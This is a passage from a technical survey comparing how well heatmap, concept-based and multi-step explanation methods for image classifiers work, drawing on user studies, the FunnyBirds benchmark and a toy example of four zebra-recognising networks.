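| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Input gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves, where participants mainly needed to see that the evidence lay in the background. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also improved results there by a statistically significant amount. On the leaves, only the input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients improved results significantly. No method helped with the foxes. The experiment did not include LIME or SHAP.

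Deletion scores, a common automatic measure of faithfulness, predicted poorly which maps would help people. In the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. Deletion is a doubtful measure of faithfulness, so this result doesn't show that faithfulness makes explanations less useful.

Colin and colleagues suspect that attribution maps fail when people need to know which feature the network uses, not just where it is in the image. They found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This is some evidence for their explanation, but the three tasks also differ in many other ways.

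### Concepts on the same tasks

Fel and colleagues used the same procedure to test the concept-discovery methods ACE and CRAFT. One group saw only CRAFT's concepts, and another also saw where each concept appeared in the image:

| Shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap for the task | 82.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
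| CRAFT, concepts and locations | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

CRAFT succeeded clearly on the huskies and wolves, but only when it combined the concepts with their locations. Concepts alone scored only about 2 points higher than Grad-CAM. On the leaves, even the full version scored only about 1 point higher than the best heatmap.

The fox results challenge Colin and colleagues' suggestion, because CRAFT is meant to supply the missing "what", yet participants who saw its explanations did no better than those who saw none. Either they mainly lacked something else, or CRAFT's concepts did not capture the difference the classifier uses.

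The two papers report the same results for heatmaps and for no explanation, so Fel and colleagues apparently reused them. Some of CRAFT's lead could therefore come from differences between the participant groups. The papers also share several authors, so a replication by another team would be valuable.

### Convincing explanations of wrong predictions

Someone who relies on a classifier also needs to notice when it is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people do this, with 950 online participants in 19 studies. It compared Grad-CAM with three models designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small image patches, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with patches from training photographs.

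In one task, participants saw one prediction and its explanation, then judged whether the prediction was correct. On photographs of birds, people who saw Grad-CAM maps accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. People who saw explanations from the other three methods accepted 53.6 to 62.8% of the wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, meaning that people given an explanation tend to believe the prediction. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, so the study can't show how much of this belief the explanations caused. They left out such a group because they had hidden the class names, so participants without explanations would have had nothing to judge.

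In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and had to choose the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, they were right 71.2% of the time when the model's prediction was correct, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. When they were asked instead which class the model had chosen, they answered correctly for 53.6% of the wrong predictions. When the model was wrong, the maps therefore gave some indication of which class it had chosen, but almost none of which class was correct.

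Participants also overestimated their understanding. After the task they rated it 3.8 out of 5 on average, which fell to 3.5 once they saw their results. Even so, they wanted a model to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones, before they would give up explanations.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE requires finer ratings than people can reliably give, and that participants did not see how strongly the model matched each training patch to the image. The second criticism applies to the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree but not to those for Grad-CAM.

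### How many concepts people can use

An explanation with hundreds of concepts may be too complete for anyone to follow. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online participants to predict the output of a scene classifier. Three groups received explanations that scored each of four scenes as a weighted sum of concepts. They checked each photograph for 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the computer calculated the scores from their answers. A fourth group saw ten example images for each scene instead.

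| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

With more concepts, people took longer and missed more of them. The researchers used only photographs for which the full explanation gave the right answer, so people could have scored 100% by recognising every concept correctly.

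The gain over example images is small, and the results are not fully comparable. For the concept groups, the researchers counted the scene with the highest calculated score as the prediction, rather than the scene the participant named.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend at most 32 concepts, a limit that depends heavily on people's preferences. When participants chose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Prediction accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, so the experiment does not identify a number at which accuracy drops sharply. It suggests that an explanation with 8 concepts may work as well as one with 32 and take much less time.

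### Newer studies with people

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran a user study of FaCT, the model with concepts built into its computation. They showed 38 volunteers the ten images that most strongly activated a concept and asked them to rate how interpretable the concept was on a five-point scale. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts as much more interpretable than the channels of a similar network without the added concepts.

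The volunteers rated each FaCT concept either with or without a map of the pixels that activated it. Maps raised the scores of concepts from early layers by about half a point. But the published comparison covers concepts that scored 2.5 or less without the maps. Some of these probably scored low by chance, so their scores would tend to rise on a second rating anyway.

A high rating also doesn't show that volunteers understood a concept correctly or could predict what the model would do. Liu and colleagues, who extended LIME, Kernel SHAP and similar methods to concepts, report that concept-level explanations helped people apply what they had learnt to further tasks, in a study closer to practical use.

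### Language models in place of participants

Testing many methods on people is slow and expensive. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) therefore used language models as participants in *ConSim*. They explained classifiers that sort texts, for example biographies by occupation or film reviews by sentiment. GPT-4o-mini read which concepts mattered for each class and usually saw some texts with the classifier's predictions. It then predicted the classifier's output on new texts that came without explanations. Running 24,560 versions of the experiment cost about $7, whereas Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one method on one task with people costs $50.

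With the real class names, explanations made no difference, probably because GPT-4o-mini could classify the texts without them. When the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", explanations clearly helped. Concepts from NMF, which CRAFT also uses, ranked first overall and beat no explanation in 65% of comparisons (counting ties as half), compared with only 47% for concepts from PCA.

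These results agreed with automatic measures better than Colin and colleagues' did. Four measures of faithfulness had rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.46 with the language model's accuracy. But the two studies measured faithfulness differently, and one tested concepts on text while the other tested heatmaps on images.

Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro ranked the methods in almost the same order as GPT-4o-mini, with NMF first in every case. But language models could produce similar rankings that still differ from people's. Poché and colleagues acknowledge there is "no actual proof" that people would produce a similar ranking.

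*ConSim*'s main evidence that language models can stand in for people is *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), which repeated one user study on counterfactual and causal explanations. The language models reproduced most of the user study's conclusions, but the results depended on the model and on details such as whether it had a memory. This is encouraging for cheap first tests, but the study did not cover concept-based explanations or heatmaps. *ConSim* also used models from 2024, and a more capable model might get more from an explanation than a person could, so researchers would need to check again whether its results agree with people's.

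### What prediction tests leave open

The image experiments by Colin, Fel, Kim, Ramaswamy and their colleagues all tested explanations of convolutional networks, and their participants were online workers who chose among at most four classes. These experiments show that explanations can help lay people predict a classifier's output after a few minutes of training. A doctor who uses the same system every day might learn more from an explanation, or might need a different one. The methods may also rank differently on vision transformers.

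None of the studies described here compared heatmaps, concepts and multi-step explanations of the same model across matched groups of people. The combined results of Colin and colleagues and Fel and colleagues come closest, but they don't include multi-step explanations.

Adding such a group would not be enough, because people can predict a model's scores perfectly from an explanation that gives the wrong steps. Suppose one group learns the steps network D uses, and another is told that D uses network A's steps. Both groups could predict D's score for every image, since A and D always return the same score.

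Researchers could instead ask people what would happen to the zebra's score if the horse shape were removed while the blocking unit v was held at 0. Those who had learnt A's steps would wrongly expect the score to fall.

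## A fair comparison across the families

The methods explain different things and need different input from the user. In the first table, "once named" means someone must look at examples and name the concepts the method finds.

| Method | What it explains | In what terms | Concept-level? | Multi-step? | What it needs from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | One score for one image | Image locations | No | No | Access to activations and gradients |
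| LIME | One output for one image | Superpixels | Only if the parts are concepts | No | Regions, baseline, kernel width |
| Kernel SHAP | One output for one image | Regions | Only if the parts are concepts | No | Regions, baseline |
| Network dissection | One unit | Labels | Yes | No | Images with labelled concepts |
| TCAV | A class | Chosen directions | Yes | No | Examples of each concept |
| ACE, ICE | A class | Discovered directions | Once named | No | Images of the class, names |
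| CRAFT | A class or one image | Discovered directions | Once named | With sub-concepts | Images of the class, names |
| ACD, Owen values | One score for one image | Nested regions | No | No | Starting regions or a tree |
| HINT | Units of a layer | Categories | Yes | No | Images labelled by category |
| HOLMES | One prediction | Named parts | Yes | No | Pictures of each part |
| CHAIN | One prediction | Labelled concepts | Yes | Yes | Labelled concepts, a layer for each kind |
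| VCC | A class | Discovered concepts | Once named | Yes | Images of the class, layers, names |
| CRP | One prediction | Channels | Once named | Yes | Access to the network, names |
| Attribution graph | One output for one text | Learned features | Once named | Yes | A replacement model, names |

The second table shows the results for the four zebra networks. Unless the first column lists something else, the input is the zebra on grass and the numbers are for stripes, shape and grass.

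| Method | A | B | C | D | Networks it confuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (body, grass) | 8, 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | B, C and D |
| LIME or SHAP (body, grass) | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | All four |
| SHAP, horse beside deckchair (chair, horse, grass) | 2, 2, 1 | 4, 0, 1 | 0, 4, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | A and D |
| SHAP with concepts | 2, 2, 1 | 4, 0, 1 | 0, 4, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | A and D |
| Network dissection, last convolutional layer | Three labels | Same | Same | Same | All four |
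| Network dissection, later units too | Adds "zebra" | Adds nothing | Adds nothing | Adds "zebra" and "NOT horse" | B and C |
| TCAV, ten photographs, two of them faint | 0.8, 0.8, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.8, 0, 1 | None |
| Concept derivatives | 4, 4, 1 | 4, 0, 1 | 0, 4, 1 | 4, 0, 1 | B and D |
| Concept deletion | 4, 4, 1 | 4, 0, 1 | 0, 4, 1 | 4, 4, 1 | A and D |
| Sobol indices | 0.55, 0.55, 0.09 | 0.94, 0, 0.06 | 0, 0.94, 0.06 | 0.57, 0.49, 0.05 | None |
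| ACD, horse beside deckchair (chair, horse, grass) | 2, 2, 1 | 4, 0, 1 | 0, 4, 1 | 4, 0, 1 | B and D |
| HINT | Same scores | Same | Same | Same | All four |
| CHAIN, equal counting and no penalty | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 4, 0, 1 | 0, 4, 1 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 | A and D |
| CRP | 2, 2, 1 | 4, 0, 1 | 0, 4, 1 | 4, 0, 1 | B and D |

TCAV and the Sobol indices distinguish all four networks, but neither reveals D's blocking unit. TCAV would also fail to distinguish B from D if all ten photographs were clear.

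### FunnyBirds: birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds* (2023), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth compared several kinds of explanation on computer-generated birds. Each bird has a body and five removable parts (beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail), and each of the 50 species has its own combination of them. To remove a part, the researchers rendered the bird again without it instead of covering the part with a grey patch. They also removed random parts from half of the training images, so the networks they tested had already seen birds with missing parts.

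To compare heatmaps with other kinds of explanation, they convert each explanation into a set of important parts and, where possible, a number for each part. For a heatmap, this number is the sum of the attributions inside the part. They then compute three scores from 0 to 1:

- Completeness measures whether the important parts are enough for the prediction, whether removing them changes it, and whether the explanation leaves out parts that don't matter.
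- Correctness is the rank correlation between the parts' numbers and the drops in class score when each part is removed. It is rescaled so that 0.5 means no relation.
- Contrastivity measures whether explanations for two other species highlight the parts that each of them shares with the bird.

| Method and network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
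| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients, VGG-16 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| LIME, VGG-16 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| LIME, ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Grad-CAM's correctness of 0.55 on ResNet-50 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.10, which is hardly better than a random order.

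LIME gets 0 on two scores because it was not tested on them. Both scores need a number for each part, and Hesse and colleagues treat LIME's output as a yes-or-no map of important pixels, which gives none. But a correctness of 0 would normally mean that a method ranks the parts in exactly the reverse order, which is much worse than guessing. LIME also computes a coefficient for every superpixel, which could have supplied the missing numbers. On completeness, the only score it was tested on, LIME beats Grad-CAM on ResNet-50.

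The conversion also affects ProtoPNet. Hesse and colleagues fill a box around each patch that matches a training image with a single value, whereas *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024) multiplies each part's outline by a similarity map. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single correct conversion, call comparisons between explanation types "not absolutely fair", and doubt that one score is enough to compare methods.

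The correctness score also depends only on the order of the parts, not the size of their effects. For the horse beside the deckchair, removing the chair, the horse or the grass lowers network D's output by 4, 4 or 1, respectively. SHAP's values of (2, 2, 1) put the parts in the same order, so they get a perfect correctness of 1, although the values for the chair and the horse are only half the real effects. Grad-CAM's (4, 0, 1) gets 0.5. The second limit is that an explanation can't get a higher correctness score by revealing the blocking unit, because network A has the same removal effects as D.

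Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extend this approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They rightly argue that an explanation can reproduce a model's output without reflecting how the model reached it. But their own reference is the change in output after removing a component, so it would not distinguish A from D either.

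### Comparisons based on people's labels and ratings

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023), in *A Protocol for Evaluating Model Interpretation Methods From Visual Explanations*, compare methods for finding the internal features a network relies on. They extend each method to produce heatmaps, then label each heatmap with the annotated part it overlaps most, such as a bird's wing.

Their score for a part adds up the IoU values of a method's heatmaps that overlap the part well enough, then divides by the number of such heatmaps from all methods. Suppose one method has two heatmaps for "wing", with overlaps of 0.6 and 0.4, and another has one, with an overlap of 0.5. The first method scores 1.0/3 = 0.33 and the second 0.5/3 = 0.17, although both have an average overlap of 0.5. A method therefore scores higher if it finds a part more often, as well as if it outlines the part more accurately.

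The protocol compared ProtoPNet with the concept discovery method behind ConceptSHAP and with VEBI, which selects the units most relevant to each class. VEBI did best overall, but Oramas had helped to invent it. The comparison also replaced VEBI's last step with Grad-CAM, so the result does not exactly describe the published method.

DFKI points out that reference explanations based on human annotation test plausibility, while those derived from how the data were generated can test faithfulness. By this distinction, the protocol measures plausibility.

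Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, collected ratings of heatmaps and concept-based explanations on the same scale. Twenty-four people rated 20 methods and generally preferred heatmaps. One question was whether the explanation matched how the raters would explain the class themselves, which again measures plausibility. The concept-based explanations came from concept bottleneck models, which explain their own predictions, so the ratings compare different models as well as different kinds of explanation.

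### ConEx and what a single heatmap discards

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, score Grad-CAM, SHAP and a concept-based heatmap together. ConEx builds its heatmap in four steps:

1. Ask a language model for visible attributes of each class, and use a segmentation model to find them in images.
2. For each attribute, subtract the average activations of segments showing other attributes from the average activations of segments showing this one. The result is the concept's direction.
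3. For a given photograph, map where each concept appears and multiply the map by the relevance that LRP assigns to the matching channels.
4. Blank out each concept's area and record how far the class probability falls. Use these drops as weights to add the concept maps into one heatmap.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ConEx had the best insertion score, at 59.1 compared with 54.8 for Grad-CAM and 47.0 for SHAP. It also had the best deletion score, where lower is better, at 8.5 compared with 12.7 for Grad-CAM and 15.5 for SHAP. However, step 4 measures nearly the same thing as the deletion test, which gives ConEx an advantage. When Elisha and colleagues used Grad-CAM instead of LRP in step 3, ConEx still scored 58.7 on insertion and 8.9 on deletion in a separate test, so most of the gain over plain Grad-CAM came from the other steps.

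ConEx also did better than Grad-CAM on FunnyBirds in completeness (0.78 against 0.70), correctness (0.64 against 0.56) and contrastivity (0.92 against 0.68). But ConEx received the five true bird parts as its concepts, so the test did not cover concept discovery, and the other methods had no such help. The test did not include SHAP. Grad-CAM's contrastivity was 0.10 lower than in the original FunnyBirds results for a ResNet-50, which suggests that the set-ups differed.

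The tests of ACE and ICE did not include Grad-CAM or SHAP, so the results don't show how ACE and ICE compare with them. Elisha and colleagues also excluded Visual-TCAV, which maps one user-chosen concept at a time, from the main comparison. They argue that insertion and deletion would put it at a disadvantage, because no single concept should explain a whole prediction.

A combined heatmap discards the concepts' names. If someone renamed every concept in ConEx, the final map and its insertion and deletion scores would stay the same. It also discards how much each concept contributed at a given location. On the zebra, with exact directions for the three concepts, step 3 gives these values at the body:

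| Network | Stripes map | Shape map | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Blanking out the body lowers the score to 1 in every network, so the weights from step 4 are the same too. ConEx's final map is therefore identical for all four networks, even though its separate concept maps distinguish B from C. A heatmap also cannot show a concept without a location, such as a sepia tone, or the steps between concepts.

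### What a comparison has to measure

Heatmaps, concepts and graphs can all help someone predict how a network responds to a change. A fair comparison could start from such predictions, but it would need other measurements as well:

- Output under realistic interventions: every explanation should predict the class score after the same changes to the same images. For ordinary photographs, Klotz and colleagues use an image generator to remove one kind of object while keeping the others. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) similarly removes a concept from images of a class and measures how the concept's importance changes.
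- Error over all classes: suppose network A's classifier also scores "horse" as 3h. On the zebra photograph, removing either the stripes or the shape lowers the zebra score to 1. But without the stripes the classifier's answer changes to "horse", and without the shape it remains "zebra". An explanation of the zebra score alone would miss this.
- Explanation size: longer explanations can contain more information. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, fix how reliably a region must preserve the prediction and then compare the sizes of the regions. This doesn't work for a graph. Hesse and colleagues leave size out because a heatmap takes up a lot of memory but is easy to read, while a short formula can be hard to read. Reading time would be a more comparable measure.
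- Random controls: an explanation should do better than one with the same parts and shuffled numbers.
- Correct names: a unit or direction called "stripes" should respond when only the stripes change.
- Correct intermediate steps: changing an earlier concept inside the network should change the later one as stated.
- Stability: the explanation should stay similar when researchers repeat the method or retrain the network. In FunnyBirds, retraining changed the mean scores of two gradient methods by at most 0.039, but changed individual measures by up to 0.126.
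- Cost: this includes people's time for labelling and naming concepts as well as computation. RISE, a heatmap method that uses many random masks, would take about 50 hours to evaluate on 2,500 FunnyBirds images.
- Human prediction: people should be able to predict the output from the explanation. Their impressions are a poor substitute. In HIVE, Kim and colleagues found that participants considered 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

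In ConEx's user study, participants matched a highlighted concept to the right set of examples 72% of the time with ConEx and 58% with ACE. This shows that ConEx's concepts were easier to recognise, but not that they helped anyone predict the network's output.

### The test on network A

Removing the grass lowers network A's score for the zebra on grass from 5 to 4, and removing any one of the body, the stripes or the shape lowers it to 1. We predict these scores by subtracting each explanation's numbers for the removed parts from 5. The region map from LIME or SHAP assigns 4 to the body and 1 to the grass. In the two-step graph, a unit adds 4 points when stripes and shape occur together, and a separate link adds 1 point for grass.

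| Removed | True score | Region map | Concept derivatives | Concept Shapley values | Two-step graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Body | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Stripes | 1 | No prediction | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Shape | 1 | No prediction | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The derivatives (4, 4, 1) fail for the body because they count the same 4 points twice. The Shapley values (2, 2, 1) fail for the stripes and the shape because they divide those 4 points between two concepts that are each necessary. The Shapley values are correct as a division of the score, but they are easy to misread as removal effects.

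Derivatives and Shapley values both have an average error of 1 point. The derivatives would have no error if the test left out the body, and the Shapley values would have none if it left out the separate removal of stripes and shape. Researchers therefore need to choose the interventions before they see the results. They also need to decide how to count missing predictions. The region map has no error if they ignore the gaps, but if they count a gap as "no change", its average error is 2 points, the worst of the four.

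As a random control, we can exchange the number assigned to stripes with the one assigned to grass. This raises the average error from 1 to 1.75 points for both the derivatives and the Shapley values, so the original numbers contain some information about the effects of removal.

The graph's predictions are all correct because it states that stripes and shape matter only together. The two steps are unnecessary, since the one-step rule "stripes and shape together add 4 points, and grass adds 1" makes the same predictions and is shorter.

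This test also cannot check whether the names are right. Swapping "stripes" and "shape" changes none of the predictions, because the two have the same effect on A's score. In network B, the same mistake would show up, since removing the stripes lowers the score to 1 and removing the shape leaves it at 5.

The test also cannot check the steps, because all four predictions from network A's graph are correct for network D as well. Checking them requires the stricter test of removing the shape while holding D's blocking unit at 0.

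### Whether methods with different purposes should share a scale

Ranking these methods on one scale may seem unfair. Network dissection describes units and makes no prediction about a particular photograph, so it would come last in the test on network A, but that would not show a flaw in the method. Shapley values would score worse for not measuring something they were not designed to measure. They are correct by definition for someone who wants to divide the 5 points according to Shapley's rules, and a removal test is irrelevant to that purpose.

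One response is to adapt each method to the question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) does this for heatmaps by modifying Grad-CAM and SHAP to answer contrastive questions, which ask why the network chose one class and not another. The results apply to the modified versions, which may not be the ones people use. The paper also excludes concept-based methods.

The objection is convincing against a single overall ranking, but weaker against a comparison for a stated purpose. Someone who wants to know what a classifier would do if the stripes were removed needs to know which explanations predict this correctly, which predict it wrongly and which make no prediction. These differences matter to that user whatever the methods were designed for. A separate ranking for each question can show them, as long as it records a missing prediction as missing rather than as a score of 0.
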